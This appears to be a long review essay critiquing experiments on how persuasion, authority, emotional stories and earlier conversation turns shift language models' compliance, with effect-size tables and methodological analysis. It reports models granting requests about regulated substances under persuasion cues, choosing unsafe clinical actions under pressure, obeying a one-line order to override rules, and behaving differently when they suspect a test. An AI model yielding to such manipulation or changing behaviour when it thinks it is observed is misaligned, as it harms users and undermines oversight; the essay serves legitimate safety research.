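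A scheduling experiment in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) shows how much the baseline can matter. Some model-driven agents falsely told others that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim, then asked the same question again with the conversation unchanged. Only 58% of the replies repeated the false answer. Removing the messages that a search had identified as supporting the claim reduced false answers to 2%, while removing the same number of messages at random reduced them to 41%. Comparing the 2% with the original cases, where every agent had accepted the claim, would overstate the effect of the targeted removal as 98 points instead of 56, because false answers fell by 42 points when the question was repeated with nothing removed.

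Repetition seems to have helped the false claim persist, because 50% of answers were still false when only the most important message was removed. This effect may not be general, though. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* (2026), models playing social-media users saw a statement repeatedly and later rated its truth, and the effect of repetition depended on the model.

The same caution applies to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, which reports that Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods about films and novels nearly half the time after a nudge from the user. None of the five chatbots could always distinguish its own true statements from its false ones, so the nudge may not have caused all of the errors.

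### When a changed answer is no fault

Every message in the six-model study argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would have scored 100%. On questions where models had previously been persuaded, Huang and colleagues raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60.1% to 95.0% by instructing it to keep to correct answers when given persuasive arguments. The instruction may have helped the model reject bad arguments, or it may have made the model less responsive to arguments in general. Giving the model good arguments against its wrong answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

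Even a false argument can justify some doubt if the model can't check it. If a user supplies what look like new statistics about a treatment, a somewhat less confident answer is appropriate, though a complete reversal usually isn't. A yes-or-no score can't distinguish a complete change of view from a small drop in confidence, from just above 50% to just below it.

A judge must be open to argument to give the parties a fair hearing, but must not simply side with the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines this problem using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Suttle and Lillis chose cases in which at least one judge had dissented, reasoning that competent experts could defend either outcome. Models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides, and other models then decided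 the cases.

There is no correct verdict to check against, so Suttle and Lillis measure how much the decision depends on who argued each side. If a model sides with the tenant in 70% of trials when the tenant has the stronger advocate, and in 40% when the landlord does, the advocates account for the 30-point difference, because the facts and the law are the same in both. The ideal difference is somewhere between 0 and 100 points, depending on how much the stronger advocate's arguments actually add. The test is also fairer than one in which a single user argues unopposed, because the model hears both sides. When only one case is presented, moving towards it may be sensible.

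Wang and Koch tested models on moral dilemmas, which also have no agreed answer. They measured the probability of each answer on a seven-point scale before applying any pressure. They also ran trials that only reminded the model of its earlier answer, so that they could separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the reminder. Models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards an opposing position that was one or two points from their own, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. A model that agreed with whatever it heard would not show this pattern. Wang and Koch also tested four models on 17 factual questions, and one of them, Qwen-3.7-Max, did not move towards the false position at all.

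### GPT-4o and the freely chosen essay

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) adapted the induced-compliance task from research on cognitive dissonance. GPT-4o wrote an essay praising or criticising Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales, having been told to disregard the essay and give its "true perceptions".

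Their second experiment used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. In the free-choice conditions, the user said that the model could write either kind of essay but one would be more useful. In the others, the user demanded one kind. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, where higher numbers are more favourable to Putin.

| Essay | No choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
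| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Without a choice, praise raised the rating by 0.95 compared with the control essay, and criticism lowered it by 0.81. With a choice, the shifts were 1.24 and 1.09. Offering a choice added almost 0.3 in each direction, but the shifts without it were already about three-quarters as large.

Lehr and colleagues accept that the larger part may arise simply because a page of praise earlier in the conversation makes further praise more likely. They argue that this can't explain the effect of choice, because the model wrote the same kind of essay either way. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human sense of self, though not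 consciousness or free will.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, dispute this interpretation. They repeated the first experiment three times, independently reproducing the basic effect, and added conditions in which the user supplied the essay. Ratings still moved in the direction of the essay, although the model had not written it and so had no behaviour of its own to justify.

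The experiments by Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so they do not test the more interesting quarter of the effect. Their argument about wording is more relevant to it. They point out that small and apparently arbitrary changes to a prompt often change a model's output, and they see no evidence that the words about free choice work differently. The free-choice prompt also gave a reason for wanting one kind of essay, whereas the other prompt was a demand. An obvious next test would use many wordings of each, including polite requests that give a reason but offer no choice.

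In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence. A claim of mimicry is easier to defend, but it leaves open what the model is mimicking.

The 39-laboratory replication makes that question harder to answer, because free choice had no detectable effect on the students. If its result is right, GPT-4o resembles the people described in psychology textbooks more than the students in the largest experiment. The model may have learned the textbook pattern from its training text, although nobody has tested this directly.

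Both GPT-4o and the students in the replication shifted without a choice. In this respect too, GPT-4o was closer to the students than Lehr and colleagues suggest when they describe its large shift without a choice as atypical of people.

The effect sizes for GPT-4o and the students are not comparable. GPT-4o's favourable essay had a Cohen's d of 2.0 without a choice and 2.7 with one, whereas the students' essay had a d of 0.26. The standard deviation for the students reflects differences among thousands of people, while the one for GPT-4o reflects differences among one model's repeated answers, which vary much less relative to the scale.

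### Orders from a superior

In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) collected 10.1 million decisions from 20 models. In each scenario, the model played a member of hospital staff and chose between four actions, two of them unsafe. The control condition used the same cases without social pressure. Six other conditions added pressure, such as a command from a superior, a threat or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. The researchers wrote three versions of each pressure condition and tested every condition with and without a short reminder to verify the instruction or consult someone if it seemed unsafe.

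| Cases | Safety reminder | Harmful choices, control | Harmful choices, authority | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the study | No | 8.8% | 10.5% | 1.7 |
| Written for the study | Yes | 6.1% | 7.5% | 1.4 |
| Based on real discharge records | No | 44.4% | 48.6% | 4.2 |
| Based on real discharge records | Yes | 22.0% | 26.2% | 4.2 |
| All | No | 14.3% | 16.0% | 1.7 |
| All | Yes | 8.3% | 9.6% | 1.3 |

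Harmful choices were most common with authority and least common in the control. The overall figures are slightly inconsistent, because Omar and colleagues report an average of 16.6% without the reminder, which is higher than the rate in any single condition. Weighting the two sets of cases by size gives an increase of about 2 points instead of 1.7, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Omar and colleagues interpret the results as obedience to authority, but most of the harmful choices also occurred in the control. This is partly because the cases from discharge records included, in every condition, a request to go against the patient's care plan, such as by skipping follow-up tests to reduce workload. The control removed the superior but kept this unsafe request. Models went along with such requests 44.4% of the time when no particular person gave the order. The reminder had a much larger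 effect than authority, reducing harmful choices in these cases by an average of 22.1 percentage points.

Even an increase of 1.7 percentage points means 17 more harmful choices per 1,000 decisions, enough to matter to a hospital. The average is very precise because it comes from millions of outputs, but the cases based on real records came from only 100 discharge recommendations. The effect could be larger or smaller at other hospitals, or with staff who phrase their orders differently.

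Other researchers put 11 open-weight models through a version of Milgram's obedience experiment. A scripted experimenter ordered each model to give increasingly severe shocks. If the model refused, the experimenter urged it to continue, up to five times. Most models reached or came close to the final shock.

The experiment had no control without pressure, so this result does not show that authority had a larger effect than in the clinical study. The experimenter gave orders in all eight conditions, which varied whether the model's earlier comments stayed in the conversation, whether the last order threatened to shut the model down, and whether the software inserted shocks that the model had not chosen to give. The models might have gone almost as far without orders, since the researchers suspect that a model tends to repeat whatever action already fills the conversation.

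The software may also have raised compliance. It discarded replies in the wrong format and asked again. Some models tended to break the format when they refused, so a refusal could turn into compliance on the next attempt. A useful control would let the model choose each shock level without urging, and count a refusal in any format.

### Hardship stories and fixed rules

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories could make language models break written rules. Eight models decided nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, the rules required a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant had 672, so the correct decision was to refuse the loan. The researchers then added either a vivid account of hardship or a neutral passage on a topic such as a botanical garden.

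The neutral passage was within 10% of the story's length, so a longer prompt could not by itself explain any difference between their effects. The story changed the approval rate by an average of −0.1 points compared with the neutral passage (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4; Cohen's h = 0.003).

A result this close to zero could also occur if the models gave the same decision whatever the input. Chun and Elkins therefore included a positive control, a change that should affect the decision. For instance, raising the credit score from 672 to 700 should turn the refusal into an approval. Across all such changes, the models gave the correct new decision 82.2% of the time. Most failures came from two grade appeals, where the success rates were 44.1% and 55.3%, while the financial and medical cases reached 97% or more. The evidence that models ignored the story but followed the facts is therefore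 stronger for loans and triage than for grades.

A one-line order to approve regardless of the rules worked on seven of the eight models and shifted decisions by 51 points. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model tested separately, mentioned the emotional story every time in its visible reasoning and rejected it as irrelevant.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is absent. If the confidence interval includes zero, the effect may be tiny, or the experiment may be too small to detect a larger one. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a range of effects too small to matter. They can call an effect negligible only if the whole confidence interval lies inside that range.

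Chun and Elkins chose 3 percentage points in either direction, partly because regulators and hospitals tolerate differences of about 4 or 5 points in lending and triage. Their main result passes, but several of their further tests do not, as the table shows.

| Test | Shift (points) | 95% confidence interval | Whole interval within ±3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to 1.4 | Yes |
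| No instruction about how to treat the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to 4.6 | No |
| Story placed among the facts, rule against using it removed | +2.4 | −1.1 to 5.8 | No |
| Stronger stories written by another model | +0.6 | −3.6 to 4.8 | No |
| Three ambiguous cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to 7.1 | No |
| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 | Yes |

The immigration result is statistically significant because its interval excludes zero, but negligible by this standard because the interval stays well inside the ±3-point range. The four tests in between are inconclusive. Chun and Elkins describe some of them as within that range, but only the estimates are, and the intervals extend beyond it.

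This matters because the main experiment told the models to ignore the story. A bank that doesn't give its model that instruction is closer to the second row, where a shift of more than 4 points remains possible. The further tests make a large average effect unlikely, but they don't establish that the effect is as small without the instruction as with it.

A single model can also fall outside the range when the average is inside it. On the immigration cases, stories raised Llama-3-8B's approval rate by 6.1 points, and the lower end of the interval (3.2) was above the range's upper limit. In the main experiment, each model answered each prompt only 20 times, so a comparison of two prompts could reliably detect only shifts of about 44 points or more.

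Choosing the range involves a judgement about consequences. With a range of ±3 points, the clinical study's overall authority effect of 1.7 points would count as negligible, although Omar and colleagues treat it as a safety problem. The 4.2-point effect in cases from real records would fall outside the range. A three-point effect may be tolerable in grade appeals, but it could change 3,000 outcomes in a system that decides 100,000 loans.

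### From clear rules to open requests

The effect in the main emotion experiment was probably small in large part because the cases were clear. When a credit score is clearly below the threshold, a model's chance of approving the loan may already be close to zero, and even a technique that doubled the odds would barely change the rate. The three ambiguous cases left more room for an effect. In the academic one, which asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", approvals were 8.2 points higher with the story. The interval runs from −1.5 to 17.9, so the result justifies testing more such cases but doesn't show that stories work on them.

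Chun and Elkins compare their result with human framing effects of 0.3 to 0.8 in Cohen's h, which would make the models roughly 100 times less susceptible than people. But the human figures come from other experiments, and the study did not test people on these nine cases. People might also resist framing when the rule is numerical and the answer is obvious.

A model that shows only a small effect on loan decisions may still be persuaded in other tasks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested in both this experiment and the 2026 Wharton study, where all seven principles raised their average compliance with requests about regulated substances. The Wharton requests left the models to decide whether to help, without a threshold to apply like the one in the loan rules.

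## Wording, scoring and other explanations for a persuasion effect

A lift in compliance shows that one prompt worked better than another, but not why. The two prompts may differ in ways unrelated to persuasion. An earlier turn may give the model an example to copy, the model scoring the responses may make more mistakes in one condition, or one prompt may look more like a test. Researchers have checked some of these explanations with extra controls, and differences in wording are the hardest to rule out.

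### Differences among neutral prompts

Meincke and colleagues (2025) describe their control prompts as matched to the persuasive ones on length, tone and context. Each of the seven principles had its own control prompt, so the experiment also shows how much compliance varies with wording without persuasion. For the drug request, compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven control prompts. The average difference between two control prompts was 49 percentage points, while the average lift from persuasion was 38 points. For the insult, the average difference between two control prompts was 30 points and the lift was 39.

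The 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its control rates ranged from 19% to 57%, and two control prompts differed by an average of 19 points, more than the persuasion effect of 16 points.

Wording that the researchers considered neutral changed compliance about as much as persuasion did. Matching prompts on length, tone and context can't prevent this, because nobody has a full list of the features that affect a model's refusals. The two prompts in a pair share most of their words, so they probably differ less in these unknown features than two control prompts written for different principles. The gaps in compliance between control prompts therefore suggest that the error could be large, but they can't be used to estimate its size.

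All seven principles raised compliance on average, which favours persuasion as the explanation. Accidental differences in wording should lower compliance about as often as they raise it, so they would produce seven positive averages in only 1 of 128 experiments. But this calculation assumes that the researchers wrote the prompts without seeing any results, and in 2026 they refined the prompts by trial and error.

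A researcher could measure the error directly by writing several control prompts for each principle, differing only in a neutral phrase, and calculating the "lift" of one over another. If these placebo lifts were usually 2 or 3 points, a lift of 10 points from a persuasion prompt would be hard to attribute to wording, but if they were often 15 points, it would be little evidence of persuasion.

### Persuasive prompts against the bare request

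In both Wharton studies, the control prompt for commitment was the bare request, because that technique works by adding an earlier exchange. The control prompts for the other six principles added wording around the request, such as a short scene. The table compares those controls with the bare request.

| Experiment | Bare request | Six other control prompts (average) | Their persuasive versions (average) |
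|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, insult | 18.8% | 29.7% | 62.0% |
| 2025, drug | 0.7% | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| 2026, six substances | 47% | 34% | 46% |

For the drug request in 2025, the supposedly neutral extra wording raised compliance by 44 percentage points, and the persuasion cues added another 28. In 2026, the extra wording lowered compliance by 13 points, and the cues brought it back to about where it started. The persuasive prompts for authority (35%), liking (26%), reciprocity (31%) and unity (45%) all produced less compliance than simply asking.

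The 16-point lift over the matched control measures the effect of a persuasion cue when the rest of the wording stays the same. A comparison with the bare request shows whether a user gains anything from the whole prompt. That second comparison is the one needed to test Meincke and colleagues' warning that well-known persuasion tactics raise the chance of compliance with a dangerous request. On that comparison, their 2026 data support the warning for commitment, social proof and scarcity, and the average gain across all seven principles was about 4 points.

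A control prompt can also make an effect look smaller than it is. In both studies, the control for reciprocity offered the model a smaller favour rather than none. The increases of 7 to 9 points therefore measure the effect of a larger favour over a smaller one, and the effect of a favour compared with none could be greater.

### Information about who is asking

The 2026 prompts for unity replaced a stranger with a relative, who might also seem to a model less likely to mean harm. Compliance was 23% for the stranger, 45% for the relative and 47% for the bare request, which mentioned nobody. The 22-point lift may therefore come from suspicion of strangers as much as from favouring family. The bare request also lacked the surrounding scene, so these figures can't separate the two explanations. Testing the same scene with a person the prompt doesn't describe would help separate them.

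Authority has a similar problem. An expert's interest in a technical subject is some evidence of a legitimate purpose, so a model that complies more may be responding to that evidence rather than to status. Someone equally famous in an unrelated field would have the same status but wouldn't provide that evidence. The 2025 lift may also partly reflect reduced compliance with the control prompt, because the person vouching in it knew nothing about AI.

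The distinction matters little for safety in practice. A model usually can't check who is typing, and anyone can claim to be an expert, so the extra compliance is a weakness whichever process produces it. The distinction matters more for the "parahuman" interpretation, because a model can infer something about a requester without having anything resembling a wish to please.

### Nonsense text in place of persuasion

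When an experiment compares a persuasive prompt with one that has no added text, part of the effect may come from adding any text at all. Geng and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions, with a social framing before the second. To measure the effect of added text alone, they put meaningless filler of similar length in the same position. The table shows how often each model followed only the second instruction. Its social framings are reciprocity, liking, commitment and social proof, which Geng and colleagues call "social contract".

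| Model | No added text | Nonsense text | Social-contract framing | Share of the rise that nonsense also produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 2.0% | 12.0% | 41.1% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 64.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 57.3% | 73% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.0% | 21.3% | 38.6% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 27% |
| Average | 3.8% | 26.3% | 45.4% | 54% |

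The share in the bottom row is

(26.3 − 3.8) / (45.4 − 3.8) = 22.5 / 41.6 = 54%

so more than half of the average rise needs no social meaning. For social proof alone, the framings averaged 26%, the same as nonsense. An experiment without the nonsense control would have credited social proof with a gain of 22 points. Reciprocity, at 63%, remains far above the nonsense text.

The 54% depends on which outcome is measured, however. With no added text, the models tried to follow both instructions 87% of the time. Nonsense text cut this to 42%, but the replies that followed only one instruction split almost evenly, with 26% following the second and 30% the first. With social-contract framing, 45% followed only the second and 26% only the first. On average, then, both kinds of text made the models less likely to attempt both instructions, but only the social framing steered them towards the second.

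Subtracting the first-only rate from the second-only rate isolates this steering. Social framing changed this difference by 24 points, and nonsense changed it by only 1. The 1-point figure is an average of opposite effects, because nonsense shifted responses toward the second instruction on both Qwen models and strongly toward the first on Mistral-7B.

Nonsense text is also an imperfect control. Geng and colleagues do not assume that it has no influence, and they used only ten nonsense strings. The Qwen models sometimes copied the nonsense into their replies as a heading or label, which they would be less likely to do with an ordinary sentence. Neutral sentences, like the passages Chun and Elkins used as a control for their hardship stories, would be more similar to persuasive text.

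For six of the seven principles, the Wharton control prompts contain ordinary text of similar length, so most of those lifts don't have this problem. The exception is commitment, which has the largest lift in both studies.

### Earlier turns and examples to continue

An earlier exchange can change compliance even when it contains no persuasion. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, opening with a harmless factual question about the same type of organisation lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, with an average of 17.8.

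The choice of control could reverse the study's conclusions. After a harmless question, Haiku 4.5 granted the target request only 0.3% of the time. Door-in-the-face raised its compliance by 13.5 points compared with this harmless conversation, but lowered it by 16.0 points compared with the direct request. Jordan used the direct request as the control throughout, and found that switching controls would change the verdict on five of the nine models.

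It is unclear why a harmless question had this effect. A factual question may set a factual tone that makes an unsupported opinion seem out of place. On refusals from public benchmarks, however, the harmless question made no difference or slightly raised compliance, so researchers can't correct for an earlier turn by subtracting a standard amount.

The Wharton control for commitment was the request alone, so the 36-point lift in 2026 combines the effect of commitment with the effect of having any earlier exchange. If a harmless exchange lowers compliance with those requests too, the effect of commitment is larger than 36 points.

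The earlier exchange may also increase compliance for a reason other than commitment. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers scripted the earlier reply, so the model had not itself agreed to anything. A language model continues the text it receives, and if that text shows the assistant answering one request, the model is likely to answer a similar one next.

Earlier experiments that Jordan reviews fit this explanation. Models complied with more harmful requests when researchers inserted hundreds of example exchanges in which an assistant complied, and with fewer when they inserted examples of refusals. Jordan also cites tests of repeated attacks in which the success rate was 54.7% overall but 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. That comparison is weaker evidence, because requests that a model refuses at first are probably harder to get granted anyway.

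One test to separate the explanations would present the same earlier exchange as a transcript from a different assistant. If the lift stayed the same, it would not depend on the model being consistent with its own earlier position. Cummins and colleagues did something similar in the essay experiments, where ratings shifted even though the user had supplied the essay. Another test would replace the related earlier request with an unrelated one that the model also grants. If the lift disappeared, the similarity of the two requests would matter more than the model having complied with the first.

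### The dispute over prompt sensitivity

Researchers were concerned about wording before the persuasion experiments. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing a prompt's formatting could shift a model's performance, and other researchers found the same for changing the order of examples. According to Geng and colleagues, changes that barely affect how people understand an instruction can move a model's performance from near chance to near its best.

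Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many earlier studies searched replies for an answer in an expected format, or compared the probabilities of fixed answer options. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 paraphrases of the instructions for six benchmarks, and scored the replies both with these methods and with a model judge.

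On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under the rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings from different prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

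These figures are averages over many questions, and results on individual questions were less stable. When people checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, all 12 prompts gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%. Where wording did change the result, the changes mostly cancelled out in the average. Such changes have little chance to cancel out in a persuasion experiment with one or two requests.

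Rigid scoring cannot explain the differences among the Wharton control prompts, because the researchers used a model judge in both studies. Hua and colleagues also measured correct answers, not refusals, and kept the task the same across their paraphrases, whereas the Wharton control prompts differed in content as well as phrasing. Geng and colleagues offer closer evidence. They also used a model judge, which made no errors in a check of 200 replies, and found that different wordings of the same strategy had very different effects. Sensitivity to wording may therefore be a serious problem in persuasion experiments, even if it is exaggerated in exam-style benchmarks.

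### How a model judge can create a lift

A judge that scores replies by meaning also makes mistakes. The correlation of about 0.73 in the 2026 Wharton study shows that the judge and the human raters ranked the replies similarly, but their compliance rates could still differ, for example if the judge consistently overrated compliance.

Jordan instead measured how often the judges agreed with a human. One author labelled 100 replies, most of them chosen because a judge was likely to get them wrong. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and their label matched the human's on 81 of the 89 (91.0%). In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled as a refusal a reply that the human had labelled as compliance.

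Neither figure shows whether the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, which is what matters most for a lift. Suppose that p is the true compliance rate, s is the share of compliant replies that the judge labels correctly, and f is the share of refusals that it mistakes for compliance. Then

measured rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that persuasion has no effect, so p is 30% in both conditions, and that s is 95%. With the control prompt, the model refuses bluntly, and the judge mistakes only 5% of refusals for compliance. With the persuasive prompt, the model discusses the topic before refusing and refuses more warmly, and the judge mistakes 20% of them for compliance.

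| Condition | Calculation | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 | 32.0% |
| Persuasion | 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20 | 42.5% |

The experiment would report a lift of 10.5 points where none exists, even though the judge is right about 90% of the time overall, close to the agreement that Jordan found. Running more conversations would only make the false lift look more precise. If the judge's error rates were the same in both conditions, its errors would only shrink a real lift. For example, with the control condition's error rates in both conditions, a true lift of 20 points would appear as 18.

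Having people label a sample from each condition would fix this, because s and f could then be estimated separately and used to solve for p. The Wharton raters read only 70 conversations, so even if half came from each condition, an estimated error rate of 10% would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. Judge error is still unlikely to explain the whole 16-point lift, because the judge would have had to misclassify refusals as compliance at a rate about 25 percentage points higher in the persuasion condition. A difference of about 9 points would be enough to explain the 7-point lifts from liking and reciprocity.

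Jordan's judges saw only the target request and the reply, so the earlier turns could not influence them directly. For the benchmark requests, they still disagreed with each other more often on control conversations (18.3%) than on those with an earlier turn (11.1%).

To see how much disputed or missing labels could matter, Jordan assigned each one in whichever way would most weaken the result. The lift on Opus 5 was still at least 33.5 points. On Gemini 3 Flash, the effect could have been anywhere from −27.2 to +18.0. This method limits how far disputed labels could change the result, but it doesn't catch mistakes that both judges make.

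Some replies have no single correct label. Researchers usually validate a language-model judge by combining several human ratings into one "gold" label for each reply and counting how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that this method can favour a poor judge when more than one rating is reasonable. If raters must choose one label, people and models may resolve ambiguous cases differently, and the gold label doesn't record which cases were ambiguous.

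In persuasion experiments, partial answers are the most obvious case where scoring is uncertain. Suppose that 100 control conversations produce 60 refusals, 10 partial answers and 30 full ones, while 100 persuasive conversations produce 40, 30 and 30. Measured compliance rises by 20 percentage points if partial answers count as compliance and doesn't change if they don't. The three-level scale in the 2026 Wharton study records partial answers separately, but a single compliance rate hides that distinction.

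Guerdan and colleagues recommend giving raters an option for doubtful cases or letting them mark every label they find reasonable. In their simulations, collecting three human ratings per reply instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried.

Technical failures can also look like refusals. Reasoning models use part of their token limit on reasoning before they write any visible text. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini needed a limit of at least 2,048 tokens to return any visible text. If persuasive prompts led a model to reason for longer, a tight limit would produce more empty replies in that condition and make the persuasion effect look smaller. Jordan set the limit at 16,000 tokens and recorded the one reply it cut short as a failed call.

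### Suspecting a test

People who guess the purpose of a study may do what they think the experimenter wants, or deliberately do the opposite. Psychologists try to prevent this with cover stories, and they often ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. Field experiments largely avoid the problem. In Genschow and colleagues' study, confederates approached people on the Cologne campus, who had little reason to suspect an experiment.

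A language model can also treat a conversation as a test, which AI researchers call evaluation awareness. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from late 2026. In 43% of transcripts from automated safety audits, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. A judge model assigned these scores, so they are open to the same doubts as other judge labels.

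cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic says little about how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The same information is missing for persuasion. A model that suspects a test might refuse more in order to appear safe, or comply more because nothing real is at stake. If it were equally suspicious in both conditions, the lift would still be a real effect of the prompt, but might not carry over to ordinary users.

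If one prompt looked more contrived than the other, suspicion alone could produce a lift. In the 2026 authority prompts, a long-dead scientist appeared in both conditions but made the request only in the persuasive one. A model might treat a request from a dead scientist as a sign of fiction or a test, and its compliance could change for that reason rather than out of deference. Test awareness is less likely to explain the larger 2025 lifts. As cheema notes, it has grown as models have become more capable, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025.

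Suspecting a test is different from recognising a tactic, since a model could notice flattery and still believe the user is real. Recognition seems to have made the Wharton team's cruder tactics backfire on newer models, and it can also work against human persuaders. Jordan cites research in which negotiators who spotted the door-in-the-face tactic trusted the other side less.

Researchers can look for both kinds of awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this check may be becoming less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitoring often depends on reading a model's reasoning as well as its actions. Reasoning that doesn't mention a test is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect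 one.

A more reliable approach is to vary how realistic the conversation looks. Researchers could run each prompt pair in two settings, one obviously artificial and one as detailed and messy as a real user's conversation, for a total of four conditions. If the persuasion effect were about the same in both settings, test awareness would be an unlikely cause. If the effect appeared only in the artificial setting, it would be weak evidence of what persuasion does outside experiments. No one seems to have published such a comparison for the seven principles.

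## Effect sizes and their spread on a common scale

Most of the experiments on people and on models report compliance rates, which can be converted to odds ratios and Cohen's h with the same formulas. The pooled odds ratio for door-in-the-face comes from a 2001 meta-analysis. The other odds ratios and all the h values in this table are new calculations from published figures.

| Target | Result | Control | With technique | Lift (points) | Odds ratio | h |
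|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Door-in-the-face, original experiment | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33 | 5.0 | 0.73 |
| People | Door-in-the-face, pooled | – | – | – | 1.46 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| People | Foot-in-the-door, original telephone experiment | 22.2% | 52.8% | 31 | 3.9 | 0.65 |
| People | Foot-in-the-door, three blood-donation experiments | 31.8% | 38.2% | 6 | 1.3 | 0.14 |
| People | Foot-in-the-door, pooled | – | – | – | 2.0 | 0.34 |
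| Models | Seven principles, Meincke and colleagues, 2025 | 33.3% | 72.0% | 39 | 5.1 | 0.80 |
| Models | Seven principles, Meincke and colleagues, 2026 | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| Models | Door-in-the-face on Claude Opus 5, Jordan | 29.3% | 65.8% | 36.5 | 4.6 | 0.75 |
| Models | Door-in-the-face on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jordan | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | 0.05 | −0.78 |
| Models | Authority in clinical decisions, no safety reminder, Omar and colleagues | 14.3% | 16.0% | 1.7 | 1.14 | 0.05 |

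Two of the pooled figures depend on assumptions. The published result for foot-in-the-door is a correlation of 0.17, which gives an odds ratio of 2.0 if the two groups are equal in size and half of all participants agree. For door-in-the-face, h is 0.15 if the control rate is 16.7% and 0.19 if it is 50%.

The 2025 Wharton average is about as large as the original door-in-the-face effect, and the 2026 average is about as large as the pooled foot-in-the-door effect. The models, requests and prompts all changed between the two Wharton studies, so the fall doesn't show that the 2025 average was an overestimate. The measured effects on people also shrank, but the 95% confidence interval for the original human odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 19, which only just includes the pooled estimate of 1.46.

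Meincke and colleagues described their 2025 effects as about ten times the size typical of social science. Their h is four or five times the pooled effect of door-in-the-face, and the 2026 figure is about twice that pooled effect. Selective publication may have inflated the pooled human figures, which would make the real gap wider.

### Why the comparison is rough

The experiments differ even when their results are on a common scale. The Wharton team chose its 2026 requests because models sometimes granted them and sometimes refused, whereas the zoo trip was a request that few students accepted. The clinical figures count unsafe choices between fixed options, and the control condition involved no refusal to overcome.

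A group's odds ratio also shrinks when its members start with different chances of agreeing. Suppose a hypothetical technique multiplies everyone's odds of agreeing by 5. Half of the people start with a 5% chance of agreeing and half with a 60% chance. Their chances rise to 21% and 88%, so the group's compliance rate rises from 32.5% to 54.5%. Those two rates give an odds ratio of 2.5, although the odds ratio for each person is 5. Testing one prompt on one model snapshot doesn't mix different starting chances, so a model and a crowd could respond equally strongly and still have different odds ratios. The Wharton totals do mix prompts, which shrinks their odds ratios in a similar way.

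Odds ratios for individual prompt pairs can be extreme or misleading. In the 2025 drug data, the authority pair has an odds ratio of about 400, and the commitment pair has no finite one because compliance reached 100%. In the liking pair, compliance fell only from 99.9% to 99.6%, but the odds ratio of 0.25 makes this look like a severe backfire.

Even the order of two results can depend on the measure. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the rise on Opus 5 is larger than the fall on Gemini 3.1 Pro in percentage points, but the two are almost equal in h. The fall is much larger in odds, which dropped by a factor of 19 on Gemini and rose by a factor of 4.6 on Opus 5. Readers can therefore use the table to tell a large effect from a negligible one, but small differences between rows mean little.

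### One prompt asked a thousand times

The width of a confidence interval depends on the number of independent observations. The 2025 experiment had 28,000 conversations but only 14 prompt pairs. Running one authority prompt a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of how often GPT-4o mini complies with that prompt, but almost no information about how often it would comply with a different appeal to authority.

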